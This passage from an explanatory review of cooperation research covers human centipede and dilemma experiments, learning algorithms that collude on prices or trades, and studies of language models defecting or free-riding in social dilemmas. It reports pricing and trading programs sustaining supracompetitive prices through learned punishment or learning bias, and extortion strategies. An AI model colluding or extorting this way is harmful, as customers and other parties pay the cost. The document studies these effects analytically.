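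White earned an average of $44.85 after passing at the first move, compared with $4 for stopping. Stopping is the best choice only for a player who is nearly certain that the opponent will stop next. A White player who plans to pass once and then stop gets $16 if Black passes and $2 if Black stops, so passing earns more on average than taking $4 whenever the chance that Black will pass is above one in seven.

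Beliefs about the opponent's skill therefore matter. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment, in which students stopped earlier when they played against chess players. According to Levitt and colleagues, the chess players in that experiment stopped at the first move less often when they played against students. The payoffs were the same, and a player's own reasoning ability doesn't change with the opponent, so these shifts probably reflect what players expected their opponents to do.

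Such expectations might also explain why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently, though nobody has established this. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players are used to making deals, such as agreeing to a draw or sharing prize money. One grandmaster in their experiment explained why he kept passing: "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

Trust and kindness may not be the usual reasons for passing, however. Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, had people play 16 different centipede games without learning the results until the end. They chose the payoffs so that altruism, mistakes and false beliefs about others would lead to different choices. Altruism explained almost none of the passing, and two other explanations accounted for most of it. Some people acted as if others thought one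 step less far ahead than they did, and some made mistakes, but seldom costly ones.

People also stopped much earlier in games where the total payoff stayed the same or shrank as play went on. A review of centipede experiments by Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) found that payoffs were among the strongest influences on cooperation. Altruism may still matter at the end of the standard game. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 37 per cent of the players who reached the sixth move passed, giving up $64 even though they had nothing more to gain.

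### Deciding in a hurry

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) argued that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them selfish. In one of their experiments, people played a single public goods game in groups of four. Those who had to choose within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds. If the argument is right, an agent that always thinks before it acts may lack one source of human cooperation.

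Twenty-one laboratories repeated that experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017), following a plan fixed in advance. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed about 10 percentage points more than the other group. But about two thirds of the people told to hurry did not decide in time. Excluding them undoes the random assignment, because it compares unusually fast deciders with nearly everyone in the other group, and fast deciders may be more generous for other reasons. When the analysis included everyone, the hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less.

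Results from other experiments are mixed. Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), combined 67 studies and found 17 per cent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition rather than reflection, but only in games where cooperating didn't pay. It found no significant difference in games where cooperating could pay.

*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller overall effect. There was no detectable effect without the six experiments that had told people to rely on their emotions, an instruction that may also have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted. Some experiments in which participants complied better with the instructions, including *Is intuition really cooperative?*, have still found more cooperation under time pressure. The claim that reflection makes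 people selfish is therefore unproven, and any effect of time pressure is probably small.

### Better reasoners in a game with no known end

In a repeated dilemma with no known last round, thinking further ahead can show players why they should cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave university students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later. They put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others, almost always without telling them why. The students played one repeated dilemma after another, each with a new partner. In each round, two cooperators earned 48 each and two defectors earned 25 each, while a lone defector earned 50 and the cooperating partner earned 12. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another.

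The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games, but eventually the higher-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40 per cent.

A player who defects against a cooperative partner in these games gains only 2 points, and loses 23 points in every later round if the partner responds by defecting. The lower-scoring students still defected more often after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. They suggest that the immediate gain distracts people from the plan they meant to follow.

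Even rare mistakes add up, so if each player mistakenly defects after 2 per cent of cooperative rounds, 89 per cent of pairs will still be cooperating three rounds later, compared with 53 per cent if each does so after 10 per cent of them. In two other repeated games, where players gain nothing immediately by departing from the agreed pattern, the higher- and lower-scoring groups did not differ significantly in how well they kept to it.

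Some students defected as a strategy rather than by mistake. Proto and colleagues estimate that 44 per cent of the lower-scoring students always defected in the last five games, compared with less than 5 per cent of the higher-scoring ones. Yet even in the lower-scoring group, a student who cooperated conditionally could expect to earn 28 per cent more than one who always defected. The students who always defected failed to see what cooperation would earn them, so in this case strategic blindness prevented cooperation.

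Two findings count against the idea that the higher-scoring students were simply nicer. The groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it felt right. And when Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium at 50 per cent, but it is riskier because a player needs to be 38 per cent sure that the partner will follow it too, compared with 16 per cent in the longer games.

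In some sessions, Proto and colleagues mixed students with high and low scores. Cooperation rose over time in both groups, and by the end they earned similar amounts. The higher-scoring students apparently didn't exploit the others. They may have taught them to cooperate, since they punished defection at least as reliably as the lower-scoring students did.

People who reason better are also less likely to cooperate when it doesn't pay. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated dilemmas against computer programs. Those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection earned more and were less likely to cooperate by mistake.

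### When foresight helps

Seeing further thus helps or hurts cooperation depending mainly on whether future rounds make cooperating worthwhile. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, better reasoners gave up 2 points to protect a relationship worth much more. Near a known end, players who had learned from experience took the gain from defecting because they had little left to protect.

Even in a game with a known end, players can gain by cooperating if others will respond to it. Mao and colleagues' more selfish players cooperated for about seven rounds because some of their partners would never defect first, and the chess players who kept passing earned far more than $4. A capable AI agent that predicted its partners accurately would cooperate for just as long in these games, even if it cared only about its own score. It would not have this reason to delay defecting if it knew that every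 partner reasoned as it did and cared only about points.

Knowing how capable a partner is can also damage cooperation in games without a known end. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In Heller's model, by contrast, a partner's visible short-sightedness was reassuring. The results may differ because a weaker partner may fail to notice a chance to defect near a known end, but may defect in an open-ended game when cooperating would have earned it more. An AI agent that could tell it was dealing with a much weaker model might therefore cooperate longer when the end is known and stop cooperating sooner when it isn't.

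## How learning algorithms come to defect, collude or cooperate

People in laboratory games can read the payoffs before they play, but many programs that set prices or place trades start without a payoff table, and some keep no record that another player exists. They try actions, record what each one earns and gradually favour whichever has earned most. Whether two such programs end up cooperating depends heavily on what their trials reveal.

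### Two learners that always choose alike

Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma used so far, in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets −1. The program starts with no information except that it has two actions. It cooperates in round one, defects in round two, and from then on chooses the action with the higher average payoff. Both copies get 2 in round one and 0 in round two, so both cooperate from round three on.

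Neither copy ever gets the payoff of 3 that a lone defector would. Their records are accurate but include only what defecting earns when the partner defects too. Testing defection again every hundred rounds wouldn't change this, because both copies would test it in the same round.

Suppose instead that each program chooses at random, independently of the other. Over many rounds, defecting will earn each program an average of 1 point more than cooperating. If both cooperate half the time, for example, their recorded averages will approach 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. Once they act on these averages, both will defect and get 0.

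Counterfactual feedback has the same effect without any random trials. If a program also receives the payoff its other action would have earned, the feedback shows the 1-point advantage of defecting in every round.

The two copies' cooperation would not last long if one owner understood the game. Suppose they have cooperated 100 times when one owner switches to a program that always defects. The other copy's average payoff from cooperating starts at 2, and it keeps cooperating for 200 more rounds, until that average falls to 0, its average from defecting. The defector gets 3 in each of those rounds. Even though the other copy then stops cooperating, switching gives a higher expected total than continuing to cooperate unless the chance of another round is above about 99.5 per cent.

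### When naive learners collude

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan studied this problem for *bandit algorithms*, which are standard programs for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The programs in Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, see only their own actions and payoffs, so they cannot reward or punish a partner. Any cooperation between them is what the paper calls naive collusion. Its results depend on how the programs explore:

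| How both programs explore | What they learn in the long run |
|---|---|
| By the same fixed rule, with no randomness | Always to cooperate |
| At random to begin with, then less and less | Sometimes to cooperate, sometimes to defect |
| At random for ever, with probabilities that settle down | Always to defect |

What matters is how often the two programs choose alike. Let *x* be the share of a program's cooperative rounds in which its partner cooperated too, and *y* the share of its defecting rounds in which its partner also defected. With the payoffs used here, its average is 2*x* − (1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 1 for cooperating and 3(1 − *y*) for defecting, so cooperating looks better when

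*x* + *y* > 4/3.

For two identical copies, the sum is 2. For two programs that choose independently, it approaches 1, so defecting looks better. If the partner chose the same action in only 70 per cent of each kind of round, the sum would be 1.4, and cooperating would still look better, at 1.1 against 0.9.

A little randomness may not be enough to stop the programs from making the same choices. Some bandit algorithms add a bonus to actions they have seldom tried, and choose at random when two actions have equal scores. Two such programs may start with one cooperating and the other defecting. Each must then try its other action in round two, so both have the same records and choose alike from then on. Douglas and colleagues prove that the two programs end up cooperating as long as the bonus is large enough.

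The programs also do not have to be identical to collude. Of 73,000 simulated games between programs that gave different weights to exploration, 41 per cent ended in collusion, as did 38 per cent of 71,000 games in which one program started up to 99 rounds before the other. Small changes in the payoffs or settings often reversed the result, so an outside observer would find it hard to predict.

More exploration doesn't always make collusion less likely. If both programs choose at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever action looks better, the chance of collusion is one in four after a single trial and falls exponentially with the number of trials. But if random choices fade out gradually, the programs often defect together in the early rounds, which lowers their average payoff from defecting towards the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperating then only has to beat that payoff.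 By the paper's approximation, a partner in this case also cooperates in about a quarter of the rounds in which a program cooperates, so cooperating is worth −0.25 with the payoffs used here. Mutual defection pays 0, so the programs would probably defect, but they would probably cooperate if it paid −0.5.

A firm has little reason to choose the programs that reliably compete, which never stop exploring at random. In a market that didn't react, such a program would waste a fixed share of its choices on inferior prices. Programs that eventually stop exploring serve an individual firm better, but they can end up colluding.

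### A table that can hold a threat

Bandit algorithms cannot punish because they don't take the partner's moves into account. *Q-learning* can. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and an action. The situation might be what both players did in the last round. Each entry estimates what the action will earn now plus what the best later actions will earn, weighted by δ. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

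new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (payoff + δ × best entry in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 1/2, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 3, the highest for that situation. After another round of mutual cooperation, the new entry is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (2 + 1.5) = 3.05. If cooperation continues, the entry climbs towards 4. If the partner responds to any defection by defecting for ever, the entry for defecting settles at 3. The program has thus reached the values calculated earlier for cooperating and defecting against grim trigger, without explicitly representing a threat.

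In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that programs can find such strategies by trial and error. Their Q-learning programs set prices for competing products and could respond to the previous round's prices. The programs learned to charge *supracompetitive prices*, meaning prices above the Nash equilibrium price of the single-period game. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and both gradually returned to the high prices. This test can distinguish enforcement from a failure to learn that a lower price would be more profitable, and researchers have since adapted it for language-model agents.

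### Learning what another price would have earned

High prices can arise without punishment, even among Q-learning programs. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulated two sellers of the same product, which costs each seller 2 per unit. Customers buy from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 10, and the sellers share the market if their prices are equal. The Nash price is just above 2, and a monopolist would charge 10. At first, the programs ignored future profits and had no memory of past prices, so they could not learn to punish.

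Programs that learned only from their own results settled on a price after several thousand rounds. Across 100 runs, the median of those prices was 8.34, and none was below 5.06. When the programs could also calculate what every other price would have earned, they settled on 2.13 in every run, after about 105 rounds.

The uninformed programs can get stuck at a price even when a lower one would earn more. Suppose both sellers charge 8 and earn 3 each, half of what one seller would earn by serving the whole market at that price. A seller who cut its price to 7.90 would take every customer and earn 5.90. But its program last tried 7.90 when the rival was cheaper, earned nothing and lowered its estimate for that price. It won't try 7.90 again as long as its estimates for all other prices are below 3. A program with counterfactual feedback calculates after every round that 7.90 would have earned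 5.90. If its estimate for 7.90 starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the estimate passes 3 after seven rounds, and the program undercuts its rival.

Asker and colleagues prove that pricing programs that ignore future profits can settle only at a Nash equilibrium if they learn exactly what each price they did not choose would have earned. Without that feedback, they could settle at any available price, depending on their initial estimates, because the profits they observe at that price give them no reason to revise their estimates for the others.

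In another set of simulations, the programs remembered the last round's prices and gave future profits a weight of 0.95. The table shows median final prices, except where it gives a range:

| What each program learns from | Ignores future profits | Values future profits |
|---|---|---|
| Its own results only | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Its own results, plus the rule that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 to 3.84 | 7.50 |
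| What every price would have earned | 2.13 | 6.25 |

The programs in the middle row are given only the rule that raising a price won't bring in more customers, which any shopkeeper knows. When programs ignored future profits, this rule lowered prices more than extensive experimenting did. Programs that were still choosing random prices in 40 per cent of rounds after 10,000 rounds settled on a median price of 4.15 once the experiments stopped. That doesn't contradict the result that endless random trials end collusion, because these trials stopped and the programs had 100 prices to test instead of two actions.

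In the bottom row, counterfactual feedback stops helping because it includes what a lower price would have earned today, but not how the rival would have responded tomorrow. If the program never cuts its price, its estimates of what would follow a cut may stay wherever its starting values and early experiments left them. A threat may then appear to support the high price, even though nobody has tested it.

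Asker and colleagues tested programs without counterfactual feedback that remembered past prices but put no weight on future profits, and the median price was 8.75. Adding weight on future profits raised it only to 10, so most of the gap between the Nash price and the final price didn't depend on punishment, at least in this market. Adding sellers also lowered prices. When the programs ignored future profits and had no counterfactual feedback, the median fell to 2.84 with three sellers and 2.03 with five.

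These final prices may not apply to programs that learn while doing business. The uninformed programs that valued future profits took about 4 million rounds to settle, or almost four years if they set a price every 30 seconds. Asker and colleagues expect firms to do at least some of the training in simulations, where a bad price loses no money.

### Mistaking the rival's price for customer loyalty

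Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They use their own records to estimate how sales depend on price, charge the price that looks most profitable, add the result to the records and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when these estimates leave out rivals' prices.

In one of their examples, two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The Nash price is 2/3, and the monopoly price is 1. If both raise their prices by 0.1, each loses 0.1 in sales from its own increase and gains 0.05 from its rival's, so its sales fall by only 0.05. A program that ignores the rival's price therefore estimates that customers are half as sensitive to price as they really are.

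If the two prices always moved together, the program would estimate sales as 1 minus half its own price. The best price would then seem to be 1, the monopoly price, at which each seller would earn 0.50. But a seller whose rival charged 1 could earn 0.56 by charging 0.75.

Sellers' prices can become correlated even if they start out independent and random, as Baek and colleagues assume. If the sellers' average starting prices are similar and both below the Nash price, their programs will both raise prices. This creates a correlation in their records that makes customers look less sensitive to price, and prices rise further. Prices also end above the Nash level if both sellers start far enough above it. When the sellers start from the same average with very little random variation, the theory predicts monopoly prices in the long run if that average was below the Nash price, and no change if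 it was between the Nash and monopoly prices.

Baek and colleagues also simulated this method for 801 rental homes in the Boston area, using estimates of how real tenants choose. The median rent ended above the competitive level for most starting prices. In the cases where they tracked rents over time, it passed that level within five rounds. The simulation assumes that the rents people paid were competitive, so it shows what the method could do to rents and is not evidence that Boston landlords have colluded.

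As in the two-learner example, the program mistakes a correlation for the effect of its own action. Random price changes would correct this error if they never stopped. Baek and colleagues cite two other papers in which sellers keep making such changes independently, and prices return to the Nash level unless something else links the sellers. A program that included the rival's price in its estimates would also avoid the error. But if only one firm corrected its estimates, it would lose the high prices once its rival responded, so it might not be better off for long.

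### Collusion by threat and collusion by error

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) includes both explanations for high prices, threats and errors, in a single model of financial trading. Q-learning programs play speculators who know what an asset is worth before others do. A speculator who trades heavily on this knowledge earns more, but also moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for the others. The speculators therefore earn the most in total if they all hold back.

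When there is little random trading and many investors don't react to news, the programs learn *price-trigger strategies*. They trade cautiously while the price stays near its usual level and heavily for a short time after a large movement. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade heavily for one period, it gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded heavily and lost. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the collusive profits vanished. The researchers describe this enforced collusion as working through "artificial intelligence".

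The programs come to punish without working out the logic of punishment. While they are still choosing mostly at random, heavy trading looks best in every situation because it is safer against unpredictable rivals, so they settle into trading heavily and earning little. When the price happens to be near its usual level, they at first trade heavily there too, which returns them to the unprofitable situation and lowers their estimate of what heavy trading earns at that price. Their estimate for cautious trading hardly changes because they seldom try it. Eventually it is the higher of the two, so they start to hold back, earn more and continue. They still punish large price movements by trading heavily, because heavy trading still looks best after one.

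When there is a lot of random trading, the price no longer reveals what the other speculators did. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger strategies cannot sustain collusion in that case, even among fully rational traders. The programs still hold back, but now because of a learning bias. When a heavy trade does badly through bad luck, the program estimates its value as very low and avoids it, so the estimate is never corrected. When a heavy trade does well through good luck, the program estimates its value as high and repeats it until the results bring the estimate down to a realistic level.

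Suppose a heavy trade earns 10 or loses 8 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1, while a cautious trade always earns 0.5. A program that judged each trade only by its latest result would abandon heavy trading after its first loss. Only one such program in 32 would still be trading heavily after five attempts, even though heavy trading earns twice as much on average.

The researchers call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade heavily in a noisy market, it earned more, and the other didn't respond. In the next period, the first program went back to trading cautiously, although nothing had punished it. The two forms of collusion also respond differently to changes in the market and in the programs:

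| Change | Effect on price-trigger collusion | Effect on collusion from the learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | Lower profits | Higher profits |
| More weight on future profits | Higher profits | Almost none |
| More weight on past experience (lower α) | Depends on how fast exploration fades | Much lower profits |

A program with a low α forgets slowly, so it averages over more trials and its estimates are more accurate in a noisy market. With the most forgetful programs tested there, speculators' profits were 80 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, compared with only 10 to 20 per cent with the least forgetful. Better learning should therefore remove the collusion caused by the learning bias but leave price-trigger collusion in place where the market allows it.

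Outsiders gain when the bias disappears. In very noisy markets, speculators profit mainly from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and these people lose less when speculators compete. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, when sellers that ignore future profits learn what other prices would have earned, customers pay 2.13 instead of 8.34.

Dou and colleagues doubt that speculators would choose better programs. Each would gain by being the only one to upgrade, but if all upgraded, most of the collusive profits would disappear. Choosing how deeply to reason in Feinberg's ten-round game poses the same dilemma. In another simulation, programs that could also learn which α to use tended to settle on high values, which make them forget faster. It is less clear that real firms would hold back. A firm that could upgrade in secret would profit until its rivals caught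 up, so restraint would last only if firms could see one another's upgrades and respond quickly.

How capable a program must be to avoid the bias also depends on the market. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou explains that the bias appears when programs have little capacity to learn relative to the complexity of their environment. A more capable program in a more complicated market may therefore be no less biased. Better programs may also find new ways to collude. Slides from the European Central Bank describe later simulations by the same three researchers in which programs that plan ahead learn to push prices up together and then coordinate their selling, producing a bubble and a crash.

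### Learners in social dilemmas

Outsiders gain nothing when cooperation fails in a dilemma with no customers to exploit. Cooperation fails easily between *independent learners*, each of which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Such a learner gains 3 points when its partner cooperates and loses 1 point when it cooperates itself. It learns as if it couldn't influence its partner, so it cooperates less and less, and both end up defecting.

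However, more capable learners don't always defect more. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent learners in two simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a catch is worth more if both are nearby. Each player used a neural network instead of a Q-learning table.

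Larger networks made players more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because they helped players learn the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, that skill is attacking, which requires a player to track and hit a moving opponent, while collecting apples is easy. In Wolfpack, it is staying close to another wolf while chasing the prey, which is harder than chasing it alone. Players with small networks may therefore avoid attacking in Gathering and hunt alone in Wolfpack because they lack these skills.

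### Learning about a partner that learns

Independent learners could do better in a repeated game by reciprocating, but they seldom discover this on their own. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *a* after the learner has cooperated and with probability *b* after it has defected. Cooperating now loses 1 point and changes the expected gain in the next round by 3(*a* − *b*), so it pays when

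3δ(*a* − *b*) > 1.

For a partner that plays tit-for-tat, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so cooperating is the better choice when δ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. But two programs that start with random rules respond in much the same way to cooperation and defection, so *a* and *b* are nearly equal and each program does better by defecting. Both learn to defect in every situation before either has given the other a reason to cooperate.

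Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed a solution in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An independent learner asks which change would improve its score against the partner's present rule. Their learner also predicts how its own change will affect the partner's next change. In the repeated dilemma, this leads to reciprocity in four steps:

1. The learner calculates how the partner's next update depends on the learner's own rule.
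2. It finds that responding more kindly to cooperation than to defection makes cooperating more profitable for the partner, so the partner's next update will make it more cooperative.
3. It gains 3 points whenever the partner cooperates, so it changes its rule in that direction.
4. The partner does the same, and both move towards tit-for-tat.

In simulations, two learners of this kind reached tit-for-tat and cooperated, while independent learners ended up defecting. Tit-for-tat enforces their cooperation, so it doesn't depend on either program overlooking the gain from defecting. The independent learners, by contrast, didn't account for how their own behaviour affected what their partner would learn.

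The original method had to know or estimate the partner's rule, and it assumed that the partner was an independent learner, which was wrong when two programs using the method played each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained programs that could look back over many games with the same partner and respond to signs that the partner was learning.

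They also explained why such programs come to cooperate. A program that takes its partner's learning into account can exploit one that merely learns. Suppose the first program cooperates half the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates gets 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 per round, while one that always defects gets 0. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, and the first program gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Game theorists call this *extortion*. If two programs both follow this rule, cooperation dies out and both get 0. But each can also adapt to the other, so each pushes the other to cooperate more, which can lead to full cooperation.

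*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar result without built-in assumptions about how partners learn. The researchers trained *sequence models*, the type of neural network that includes language models, against a wide variety of partners. To do well, the models had to infer from earlier moves what kind of partner they were facing and adapt during the game. Adapting made them open to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other again led to cooperation.

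In this account, a program's ability to model its partner supports cooperation on equal terms only if the partner can put pressure on it in return. Against a partner that adapts but can't model others, the aware program in the example gets 2.5 of the 3 points the two produce each round. Two sellers that both have this ability could use it to teach each other to keep prices high.

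## Do language models cooperate less when they reason better?

Unlike simple learning algorithms, a language model can read the payoffs in its instructions, and its training text almost certainly includes the prisoner's dilemma. Some models, called *reasoning models*, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them with mathematics and planning. If other models cooperate only because they answer before working out that defection has a higher payoff, reasoning models should cooperate less.

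### Early reasoning models defected more

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four companies with and without reasoning. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to its partner, who receives twice as many. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, it ends with nothing and its partner ends with 300. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute 100 points to a fund that is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 points from its own contribution. They also used a dictator game with 100 points to share. Each model played each game 100 times.

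| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

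Cooperation falls in every pair, but by very different amounts. Only the last row compares a single model with reasoning off and on, and its cooperation hardly changed. The other pairs may differ in training as well as reasoning. A second experiment provides better evidence. Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o in the public goods game with and without reasoning. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58 per cent.

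They then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but less than GPT-4o earned in groups without o1. GPT-4o responded by contributing less, and o1 came to contribute somewhat more, but cooperation in groups with two of each still fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent.

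Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added optional enforcement to a public goods game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions grew by 60 per cent, and the group's members shared the total equally. Members of the group with sanctions also had a separate allowance of tokens, and could spend each one to give another member one token or take three away.

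Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, contributed 94 per cent of its tokens and nearly always joined the group with sanctions. Three other models that don't reason first contributed between 69 and 74 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning models averaged 48 per cent. The lowest of them, o1-mini, contributed 27 per cent and joined the group with sanctions 28 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, which doesn't fit the idea that more thinking means less cooperation. It contributed 46 per cent on the lowest setting, 55 per cent on the middle one and 63 per cent on the highest. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run. Newer models have since replaced all of those in both studies.

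### Newer models don't follow one pattern

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories based on risks from AI. In one of the 490 that have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or to speed up their development. Two copies of the same model play against each other. The table shows how often they cooperated in the stories of this type:

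| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 75% | Claude 4.5 Opus: 98% |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 3B: 77% | Llama 3.3 70B: 84% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 18% | Gemini 3 Pro: 9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B: 27% | Qwen3 30B: 13% |

The larger model cooperated more at two companies and less at the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 cooperated 49, 66 and 59 per cent of the time. Across all the study's games, there was no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how well its two copies did together. The company that made a model would be a better predictor of its choice than its capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly found that models from different companies and generations have become more alike in competitive games than in cooperative ones.

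In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against partners that followed fixed rules. The three models cooperated 57, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. The partner's strategy mattered more than which model was playing. Half the partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, and the models cooperated with them 91 per cent of the time. The other half practised extortion, cooperating just enough to encourage the model to cooperate, and the models did so 18 per cent of the time. The models also learned before the first round whether their partner had a good or bad reputation, but this had a smaller effect.

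The models differed most in the last round. When the partner was generous, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, much like Alice in Feinberg's ten-round game. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and sometimes did if it had a bad one. Cooperation did not unravel back to round one for any of the three, and they had no reason to defect that early against a partner that keeps rewarding cooperation.

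### Did the cooperative models miss the temptation?

A model may cooperate because it missed what it could gain by defecting, or it may have noticed the gain and cooperated anyway. The dictator game helps distinguish these explanations because giving away 50 points obviously leaves the giver with 50 fewer. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 per cent of trials. Missing the incentive can't explain that generosity, which may also account for much of GPT-4o's cooperation in the other games.

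The change in o1 is harder to explain. In the dictator game it still gave away 42 points on average, but its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 79 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. Perhaps o1 was nearly as willing to share but expected its partner to be less cooperative, though Li and Shirado did not test this. A player that prefers equal payoffs will do what it expects its partner to do, so it could start defecting because it trusts its partner less, even if it is no greedier and has noticed nothing new about the payoffs.

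De Melo and colleagues directly tested whether the models understood the game they were playing. They used a *harmony game*, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma but gives a player a better payoff for cooperating whatever the partner does. Older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer models cooperated every time. In one round, GPT-4o defected because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected before, which would be sensible in a prisoner's dilemma but is a mistake in a harmony game.

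The older models did misread incentives, but in the harmony game this made them defect, and correcting it raised cooperation to 100 per cent. A model that reliably identifies the action with the higher payoff in the harmony game could probably do so in the prisoner's dilemma, so Claude most likely recognised that defecting in the last round would earn more and cooperated anyway. The two generations differ in much more than reasoning, though. Newer models still did better than older ones in the harmony game when the researchers reduced how much they could think, which suggests that training contributed at least some of the improvement.

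Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before it answers, offer more direct but less reliable evidence. In the game with sanctions, Llama-3.3-70B justified contributing everything as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back about 4.6, so it loses more than 15 unless rewards or avoiding punishment make up the difference. Llama's trace did mention possible rewards, but the quoted argument rests on a mistake that many people make in public goods games, which is to assume that what earns the most for the group also earns the most for them. At least some of Llama's cooperation may therefore have been blind.

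The stories in the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, by contrast, state the temptation explicitly. The minister in the weapons story says that speeding up while the rival holds back would be "my best outcome". Claude 4.5 Opus chose limits after reading this.

The researchers also classified 12,255 traces from four models. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was bad for the two players together, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when it was good. This fits the idea that the models have different aims. But two of the four were Claude models, which usually cooperated, and the other two, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, seldom did in the prisoner's dilemma, so the pattern may partly reflect how each company's models write. A trace can also be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway.

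### The same payoffs with a different description

Language models react to a change of description more strongly than the people who played the Community Game and the Wall Street Game. Cobben and colleagues presented their games as a story, as a story with numerical payoffs, and as payoffs alone. The 15 models cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas on average when given only the story, but chose the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time when given only the payoffs.

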